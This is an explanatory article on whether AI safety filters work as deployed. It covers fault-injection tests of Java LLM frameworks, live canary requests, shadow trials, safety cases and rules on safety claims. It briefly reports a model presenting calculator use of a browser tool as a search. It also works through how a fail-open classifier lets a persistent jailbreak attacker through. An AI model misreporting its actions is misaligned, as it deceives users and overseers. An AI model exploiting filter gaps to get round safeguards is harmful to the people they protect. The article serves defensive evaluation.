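*Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* (Klymenko, October 2026) shows in detail how to inject faults into calls to language models. Java applications usually make these calls through a framework, which builds the request and determines what happens if the request fails. Klymenko tested two frameworks, Spring AI and LangChain4j.

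Klymenko built a scripted provider, a local server that uses the same protocol as OpenAI's service. A script determines what the server returns on each attempt, and when. The server also records the arrival time of every request, so Klymenko could count retries without relying on the framework's own logs. The 15 failure scenarios included:

- server errors, and rate limits with an instruction to wait three seconds
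- client errors, which a retry can't fix
- no answer for 5 seconds on the first attempt, or for 70 seconds on every attempt
- a successful response that was unreadable or contained no answer
- a streamed reply that stopped after three of eight pieces, or reported an error at that point
- streams that worked but were slow, with 1.5 or 8.5 seconds between pieces

Klymenko ran each framework with and without streaming in three setups. The first used the default settings, and the second explicitly set two retries and a two-second time limit. The third added a layer between the framework and the network, which Klymenko calls a "guard". It takes over retries and timeouts and raises an error if a reply is incomplete, but has nothing to do with safety filtering. Klymenko also ran the guard without a framework.

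The table shows how many cases met each of six requirements. A case counted only if it met the requirement in all three repetitions, though the two longest scenarios ran only once.

| Requirement | LangChain4j, default | LangChain4j, explicit | Spring AI, default | Spring AI, explicit | Either one with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry temporary failures and no others | 11/15 | 11/16 | 15/15 | 15/16 | 17/17 |
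| Wait as long as the provider asks | 0/3 | 0/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Never present an incomplete answer as complete | 16/18 | 17/19 | 16/18 | 17/19 | 21/21 |
| Limit silence, not the length of a reply | 3/5 | 4/7 | 4/5 | 5/7 | 7/8 |
| Record every outcome correctly | 5/18 | 6/19 | 16/18 | 17/19 | 21/21 |
| Make every attempt visible | 12/18 | 13/19 | 18/18 | 19/19 | 21/21 |
| Total | 47/77 | 51/83 | 72/77 | 76/83 | 90/91 |

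When the stream stopped early, both frameworks delivered the partial text as a complete answer and recorded a success. LangChain4j did the same when the stream reported an error, and its metrics recorded none of the failures. When the response contained no answer, Spring AI returned an empty answer and also recorded a success. When the provider never answered, a non-streaming call took 243 seconds to fail with Spring AI's defaults, 181 seconds with LangChain4j's, and about 10 seconds with the guard.

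The guard failed one requirement in one scenario because it stopped waiting after three seconds, and the first piece of the stream arrived after 8.5. Raising the limit to ten seconds fixed this, but the guard would then no longer retry when a provider hung for five seconds. The client can't distinguish a hung provider from a slow one until the first piece arrives.

Klymenko wrote both the requirements and the guard, so the guard's high score isn't surprising. The frameworks' failures are more informative, and other researchers can repeat the tests because the code is public. All 700 calls to working local models succeeded, including the 420 with the guard. The scripted provider doesn't reproduce a busy service, so the study can't show how often these failures occur.

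The study tested calls to models, not safety filters, but many filters are language models that an application may call through the same frameworks. If such a filter's response contained no answer, Spring AI would give the application an empty text. An application that blocks only when it finds the word "unsafe" would then let the message through and record a successful check. A team can build a scripted filter in the same way, including verdicts as well as errors, and leave the application and its network code as they are in the product.

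### Marked test requests in the live product

A team can check whether the real filter is working today by sending harmless, marked requests through the live product. Tests that use a scripted filter can't show this. Antivirus software has a similar check, the EICAR test file, a harmless file that antivirus makers have agreed their scanners will flag.

The team chooses a harmless phrase and adds a rule to the filter that flags it. A scheduled program sends the phrase through the same interface that customers use and checks that it is blocked. The phrase gives the model no reason to refuse, so a block should come from the filter. However, a product that fails closed also blocks requests when its filter is broken, so the program should also send an ordinary question and check that it gets an answer. Both requests carry a label so the team can exclude them from its usage statistics. Only the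 logging software should read the label, because if the filter or the routing code reacted to it, the tests would again take a different path from users' requests.

If a test sent one such pair a minute, about 60 pairs would give a wrong result during the one-hour monthly outage, which a ten-minute test would probably miss. In a product that fails open and skips 1.1% of checks, about 16 of the 1,440 phrases sent each day would get through.

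Marked requests detect expired passwords, missing regions, timeouts under real load and enforcement mistakes. They reveal little about the catch rate, because a fixed phrase is easy to recognise. In a two-stage filter, the phrase must trigger both stages, or the second remains untested.

### Trial runs without enforcement

A team can test a new filter on real users' requests before relying on it. In a trial often called shadow mode, the old filter keeps protecting users while the new one receives a copy of each request. The team records the new filter's verdicts but doesn't act on them. This can reveal slow verdicts under real traffic and inputs that the test set lacked, such as other languages or long documents. No user is waiting for the new filter, so the team has to count any verdict that arrives after the product's time limit as unfinished.

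In a hypothetical trial of a million requests, the old filter flags 900 and the new one flags 1,500, including 850 that the old one also flagged. Reviewers can compare the filters by reading only the 700 requests on which the filters disagree, but they won't find harmful requests that both missed. The trial also doesn't run the code that blocks content, so the team still has to test that code before switching to the new filter.

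### A record of every check

For every request, the application should record whether each check completed, separately from the verdict. It should also record the reason for any failure, the action that followed, the time taken, the number of attempts, and the build and settings. The application should write this record because the filter's own log can list a late verdict as a successful catch.

Some tools have no separate field for whether a policy check finished. One is Maiorano's harness, which by default records whether the content passed, the types of violation and the time taken. The logging standard it uses, OpenTelemetry, can mark a step as failed, but the mark may be missing if other code has already suppressed the error. Logs can also omit retries. In one of Klymenko's tests, LangChain4j's log showed one request when the provider had received three.

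A crash may stop the application from writing the record, so the team should also compare totals. If the product showed 100,000 replies in a day and recorded 99,400 completed output checks, up to 600 replies went out unchecked, even if the log contains no errors. This comparison detects skipped checks whatever their cause, but not completed checks with wrong verdicts.

### What OpenAI's simulated deployments leave out

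OpenAI based its GPT-5.5 estimates on a method it calls deployment simulation, in which a new model rewrites the last reply in old conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method's accuracy in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by comparing its forecasts with the rates they measured in live use.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations and found that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, for example, the forecast might be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

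The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. In calculator hacking, the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. They concluded that with a perfect copy of the production environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software from the product's, and they have since fixed this. For the largest errors, closely reproducing the production environment therefore mattered more than the choice of conversations.

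For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports a median error of 1.2 when it simulated the previous model on that model's own conversations. But OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5.

Because these forecasts leave out the filter, they don't show whether it receives the right text, finishes in time or blocks the reply. The original study also excludes API customers, ChatGPT Enterprise and chats with attached files, all of which may give a filter different inputs.

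In its September 2026 report on Astra, OpenAI still ran the main content and jailbreak tests without the full production safeguards, although it added protections in some tests, such as those for users under 18. For its image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI did test the end-to-end safety system, using prompts designed to produce forbidden images. A developer could extend the conversation method to filters by running each simulated reply through the output filter with the product's settings.

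### Cost, privacy and the risk of harm

Live tests cost money and sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the code, so a team can run scripted tests after every change and live tests on a schedule. A failed live test then alerts an engineer but doesn't hold up unrelated work. The engineer can retry the test, as long as the log keeps the first failure. One pair of marked requests a minute adds about 0.3% to the traffic of a service with a million requests a day.

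Trial runs and replayed conversations raise privacy questions because they use what people wrote. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allow their data to be used to improve models. Software removed identifying details, and the researchers published only totals. Completion records don't need to include message text. Developers without access to private conversations can use public ones, but when the researchers used WildChat, a public collection from 2023–2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold.

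Injecting faults into a live product could expose users to harm if it disabled the filter for everyone. A team can avoid this by using a separate copy of the product or by injecting faults only into its own marked requests. A separate copy is safer, but it may not show what happens under real traffic. Only the team should be able to trigger the faults, since an attacker who could do so would have a way around the filter. The team can run the test with harmless text, such as a question about the weather. If the product fails closed, it should block the question when the check fails. If it fails open, the question gets through, and the team needs to confirm that the skipped check appears in the log and sets off the alarm.

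### A test plan for a chatbot with two filters

Suppose a shop's support chatbot uses one remote service to check input and another to check output. The application gives each filter 1,000 ms and one attempt, fails closed, and holds back each reply until the output filter clears it. The team could test it as follows:

| When | What the team runs | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| After every code change | For each filter, a scripted service returns an approval, a block and eight kinds of failure (20 tests in all) | Only the approvals let text through, and the log marks all 16 failures as unfinished |
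| Every night | Contract tests of both real filters | The real answers have the same format as the scripted ones |
| Before each release | For each filter, 1,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless texts, with the release build, production settings and normal load | A catch rate of at least 97%, and at most 0.5% of checks unfinished |
| Before switching to a new filter | A week-long unenforced trial | Reviewers accept the new verdicts, and few are late |
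| Every minute after release | A phrase that the input filter flags, a request to repeat a phrase that only the output filter flags, and an ordinary question | Two blocks and one answer |
| Every day | A comparison of replies shown with completed checks | The totals match |

The eight failures are the seven listed above plus a successful response that contains an error object. In the input tests, the harness also confirms that the application never called the model.

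For the output tests, the team replaces the model with a stub that returns prepared replies, because the real model would refuse to write most harmful replies, leaving the filter little to catch. In the live test of the output filter, if the model answers without repeating the phrase, the harness records the attempt as inconclusive.

Suppose that before a release, the input filter blocks 965 of the 1,000 harmful messages, clears 15 and doesn't finish checking 20. The catch rate among finished checks is 965/980, or 98.5%, which is high enough, but 2% of the checks didn't finish, four times the permitted share. None of those 20 messages got through, because the chatbot fails closed. If checks on harmless messages fail at the same rate, though, the chatbot will needlessly refuse about 40 of the 2,000. The team postpones the release and finds in the log that 18 of the 20 were long messages whose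 checks took more than 1,000 ms. It raises the time limit for long messages and repeats the whole run, since the first result applies only to the old settings.

Once a month, the team misspells the name of the input filter's model in a separate copy of the product and runs the tests there. The contract test should fail if it reads the name from the same settings file. The pre-release run should fail too, because no input check finishes. The product still blocks the marked requests that contain flagged phrases, but it no longer answers the marked request that asks an ordinary question. The scripted tests should all pass, since they never contact the real model.

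## What can a developer claim from a filter test?

Suppose a company runs a homework chatbot with an input filter that fails open. Its safety team sends the classifier 1,000 English messages that ask for help with weapons or self-harm, and the classifier flags 990. The team then sends the same messages through the whole application, using the release build, production settings and normal load. The results are the same except that five of the checks that would have flagged a message time out, so the application blocks 985. After the release, the company finds in its records that 2% of input checks don't finish. The company wants to write on its website: "Our safety filter blocks 99% of harmful content."

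### Three claims that sound alike

A reader could take that sentence to mean that the classifier recognises harmful text, that the assembled system blocks it under test, or that the deployed system blocks it for users. Each meaning needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Result for the homework chatbot | What else must be true for the next claim to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier recognises harmful text | The real classifier's verdicts on labelled messages, at a stated threshold | 99.0% | The application sends the classifier the same text, waits for the verdict and acts on it |
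| The assembled system blocks harmful text under test | What a user would have received from the release build, including when a check didn't finish | 98.5% | Users' requests resemble the test messages and take the same path under similar load |
| The deployed system blocks harmful text for users | Records of completed checks, marked test requests and a labelled sample of real traffic | About 97% | For a claim about next month, the system and the way people use it stay the same |

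The 97% is an estimate that assumes the filter finishes 98% of its checks on harmful messages and catches 99% of the harmful messages it checks. The 99% comes from the test, because nobody has labelled the real traffic. If one real message in 1,000 were harmful, people would have to read 100,000 randomly chosen messages to find about 100 harmful ones. Most companies will therefore have to combine a catch rate from tests with a completion rate from the live product.

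None of the three figures measures how many students received a harmful answer, since the model may refuse what the filter lets through. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that companies should publish results with and without their safeguards. Readers can then see how much of the protection comes from the filter and how much from the model.

### Construct validity and external validity

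Construct validity is how well a test score reflects what the test is supposed to measure. External validity is how well a result holds in other settings. If a harness counts the model's refusals as blocks by the filter, its score lacks construct validity, even if every setting matches the product. If the harness counts blocks correctly but runs only on an idle server, its score may lack external validity.

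AI researchers often don't check whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, or whether its results hold in more realistic settings. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare scores. When papers defined what they measured, almost half of the definitions were contested, and the reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example. The review covers published benchmarks, not companies' filter tests, and its percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers agreed only moderately.

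One remedy is to decide what to measure before deciding how. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) borrows a four-level scheme from political science. The developer starts with a broad idea, narrows it to an explicit definition, builds instruments that fit the definition, and only then takes measurements. For the homework chatbot, the broad idea might be "students are protected", and the definition "the share of requests for help with weapons or self-harm that the filter stops". The instruments are the messages, the harness and the scoring rule.

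The scheme helps with the five timeouts because it makes clear that whether to count a message that got through on a timeout as a miss is a question of definition. The safety team should therefore settle it before anyone writes the test harness. Wallach and colleagues add that researchers must re-examine an instrument's validity whenever they use it in a new context, and that high-stakes uses call for stronger evidence.

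Validity also depends on what somebody wants to conclude. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955), "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The paper separates claims about something directly measurable, such as how many of a given 1,000 messages the release build blocks, from claims about something abstract, such as whether the chatbot is safe for students. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured.

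Salaudeen and colleagues argue that an imperfect test can still support narrower claims, so a team doesn't have to throw it away. For example, a test with a mocked filter can support the claim that the application blocks a message when it receives the verdict "violation".

A test on one category of harmful requests is weak support for a claim about "harmful content" in general. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that UK AISI's testers took about five hours to break a single model's safeguards for a narrow group of biological misuse requests, and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies admits that time to a successful attack is a rough measure, but that is unlikely to explain a thirtyfold difference. A developer who tested only the biological requests and advertised protection against "harmful content" would mislead people about most of what the phrase covers.

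### How a safety case uses filter tests

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites a UK Ministry of Defence standard under which the case must show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment".

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, write such a case for an imaginary developer. Without safeguards, its AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm, so the developer has to show that the safeguards keep the added risk below a chosen threshold. In outline, the argument is:

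1. The assistant could push the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
2. Tests of the safeguards give a cautious estimate of that risk for the month ahead.
3. The estimate is below the threshold.
4. If the risk rises towards the threshold, the developer will improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month of noticing.
5. The safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

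For the second step, the developer pays a red team, a group of people who try to get around the safeguards, and records how long each member takes to obtain answers to a list of harmful requests. During this test, the developer tells members when it would have banned them instead of actually banning them, and adds the time a ban would have delayed them. A separate test covers account bans.

A mathematical model then converts time into risk. The yearly risk is the number of attempts, multiplied by the expected damage of a successful one and by the average chance of success. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant. In the model, safeguards reduce the chance of success by using up the attacker's time. If a novice needs *r* answers and would make *Q* requests a day without safeguards, then

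time needed with safeguards = *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)

where *E*(*r*) is the extra time spent getting past the safeguards. Suppose a novice needs 40 answers and would ask for two a day. That takes 20 days without safeguards. If evading them takes another 60 days, the total is 80, and many people would give up before then.

The filter's quality enters this calculation through *E*(*r*), which the developer measures on a test version of the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues therefore include an explicit premise that the tested safeguards are a "conservative proxy" for the deployed ones, meaning they are no harder to get past. Their evidence is that the two versions differ in only one respect. In deployment, the developer trains the system against newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. In the test, it also runs this training whenever a red-team member has obtained three answers. Experts in the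 example judge that a novice couldn't use more than three answers a day, so the faster schedule doesn't make the safeguards look stronger than they are in deployment.

### What a skipped check does to the argument

The example's input classifier runs on every request. A skipped check breaks that assumption and makes the deployed safeguards weaker than the tested ones.

Suppose the input and output classifiers share a service that fails open on a random 0.5% of requests, and this never happened in the test. An attacker has a jailbreak that works on the model but that the classifiers would normally catch. If the attacker keeps sending the same request, one attempt in 200 gets through on average. At one attempt every ten seconds, each answer takes about 33 minutes, so 40 answers take about 22 hours instead of the 60 days estimated from the test.

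The conclusion might still hold because of the other safeguards. The classifiers would block about 8,000 requests before the attacker got 40 answers. If the developer banned an account after ten blocks, the attacker would need roughly 800 accounts, and the identity checks in the example would make new accounts hard to get. The risk could then stay below the threshold, but the developer would have to rewrite the argument to rely on the bans. The risk also depends on whether the classifiers fail together. If each failed independently 0.5% of the time, both would skip only one request in 40,000.

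A complete outage is a different problem, because the bans depend on incidents that the classifiers log. When neither classifier runs, the developer has no incidents to act on. If three useful answers a day really is the limit, a one-hour outage wouldn't help a novice much, but an outage that lasted months because nobody noticed a misspelled model name would.

Clymer and colleagues consider a sudden collapse of the safeguards. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appears, which leaves enough time for a one-month correction. But that month begins only when the developer notices the problem. In the personal assistant that Wu studied, one silent failure lasted 60 days. A filter failure hidden for that long would use up two of the three months before the correction began. Continuous red-teaming, which the example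 also requires, would reveal the failure only if the red team attacked the live service and not a separate copy.

The last step of the argument has a similar gap. The example's evidence that the safeguards will stay in place is the developer's own commitments and the judgement that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. But a timeout or an expired password could disable them without any outsider.

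These gaps are in one worked example, which its writers describe as highly uncertain, and they don't count against safety cases as a method. Because the case states the "conservative proxy" premise separately, a reviewer can ask for the missing evidence. The developer could supply a comparison of the two builds and their settings, the measured share of unfinished checks, and a limit on how long a failure could go unnoticed.

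### The UK institute's principles

The example safety case follows the five-step process in the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent, lists the safeguards planned for the deployed system, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute wants third parties to gather some of the evidence or assess it.

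The second step covers the deployed system, while the third can be met by testing all safeguards together or testing individual components. The institute's summary has no separate step for confirming that the developer tested the configuration it listed. The example safety case is stricter, because the developer has to defend the claim that the tested and listed configurations match. Completion records and marked test requests fit naturally under the institute's category of "maintenance safeguards", which keep the other safeguards effective over time.

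*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that companies report on their safeguards for each major deployment configuration instead of once per model, because a company may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms. Under this recommendation, a single catch rate for the model would no longer be an acceptable summary.

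### When an unrealistic test is good enough

Tests of individual components are often the right choice. Clymer and colleagues test bans separately because a red team that kept losing its accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and the results would vary more. Component tests also show what to repair. The homework company needs a better classifier to catch the ten messages it missed, and a faster service or a longer time limit to prevent the five timeouts. The test on the classifier alone is misleading only when the company presents it as a test of the product.

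A test can also make a product look less safe than it is. If the homework chatbot failed closed, it would block the five messages whose checks timed out, and a harness that counted them as misses would report 98.5% when the true figure was 99.0%. A test that leaves out account monitoring will also overstate what a persistent attacker can achieve. Such errors are fairly harmless in a claim of the form "at least 98.5%", which remains true, but Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations may "cry wolf" and burden companies for no reason.

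No test can match deployment in every respect, because future users and attackers will write messages that nobody has collected yet. Using the same procedure is also neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid measurement, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out in its discussion of how researchers compare the success rates of attacks on AI systems.

The stronger a developer's claim about a filter, the smaller the difference between testing and deployment that could make it false. If a filter catches 99% of the harmful requests it checks, the claim that it "blocks at least 95%" stays true until about 4% of harmful requests go unchecked, while "blocks at least 98.5%" becomes false at about 0.5%. In the homework chatbot, 2% of checks don't finish. If that rate also applies to harmful messages, the first claim is still true but the second is false. A team that wants to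 make the stronger claim therefore has to investigate differences that it could otherwise ignore.

### What the rules require

The European Union's rules mainly govern how developers test, while the American rules discussed here mainly govern what companies say. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) states that developers may demonstrate compliance by other means. The Act is binding, and the Commission has had the power to enforce its rules for these models since 2 August 2026.

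Signatories to the code recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work. The code also requires evaluations to match the abilities of likely misusers and the context in which people will use the model, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). It requires appropriate safeguards throughout a model's life, according to the institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). A developer whose only evidence was a single test on an idle server would struggle to meet these commitments. But the code's safety chapter covers models with systemic risk, not every chatbot built on them, and it doesn't prescribe a catch rate.

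When lawmakers were still working out the details, Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) noted that no standards existed for the quality of such evaluations. They proposed four, including external validity.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, from making "any materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk (quoted in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*). The ban also covers large developers' statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains. Large developers must also publish the results of their risk assessments and say whether outside evaluators took part.

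The ban covers claims about catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. A frontier developer's claim that its filter stops requests for biological weapons could fall under the ban, but the homework company's sentence would not. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, lawmakers also exempted statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. It is unclear how this exemption would apply to a developer that honestly relied on an unrealistic test. A developer whose logs recorded thousands of skipped checks would probably have more trouble defending a figure that left them out.

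SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists the categories, which include harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. If a filter silently failed for a month without causing such harm, the developer would probably not have to report it.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims about almost any product, including the homework chatbot. Its long-standing policy requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. In 2025 the FTC applied this policy to Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, the company had prepared the underlying model only for academic writing, and independent testing found it was only 53% accurate on general-purpose text. The dispute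 was in effect about external validity. The settlement bars Workado from making such accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

In a 2024 case, the FTC accused the security company Evolv of exaggerating how well its scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. At one school, the scanners missed a seven-inch knife that was later used in a stabbing. The school then raised the sensitivity, and about half of the alarms were false, according to the FTC. The scanners' detection and false alarm rates both depended on the sensitivity setting, and an AI safety filter's rates also depend on a setting.

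Settled law requires companies to have evidence for their factual claims. The Workado and Evolv cases show how the FTC applies this rule, but both ended in settlements, so no court tested the allegations at trial. In September 2025 the FTC also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, but such an order only demands information and doesn't imply that a company broke the law. No FTC case seems to have dealt with an AI safety filter that worked in tests and failed in deployment.

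### Rewriting the claim

The homework company overstates its evidence when it says "Our safety filter blocks 99% of harmful content". The team got the 99% by counting the filter's verdicts, not blocked messages. "Harmful content" includes hate speech, content in other languages and the chatbot's own replies, and the team tested none of these. The present tense suggests that students get this protection now, but the company's records show that 2% of checks don't finish.

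The evidence supports a statement like this:

> In November 2026, the chatbot's input filter blocked 985 of 1,000 English test messages that asked for help with weapons or self-harm (98.5%; 95% confidence interval 97.5–99.1%). The test used the released version with its normal settings and traffic. Five checks timed out, and those messages got through. Since the release, about 2% of all input checks have not finished. The filter therefore probably blocks about 97% of such messages from users, or fewer if harmful messages time out more often than others. The test did not cover other languages, long conversations or people who try repeatedly to get past the filter.

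The confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which messages the team picked, so the statement also has to describe in words how the test differs from the live service.

On its homepage, the company could use a shorter statement, such as "We estimate that our filter stops about 97% of the kinds of dangerous English requests we tested", and link to the full one. Advertising only the 98.5% might be literally true, but it would omit a lower figure that the company already knew.

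If the company had tested only the classifier, it could still report that the classifier recognised 990 of the 1,000 messages, and add that it hadn't tested whether the chatbot blocks them. OpenAI made a similar disclosure about GPT-5.5, reporting that UK AISI had been unable to verify the final safeguards.
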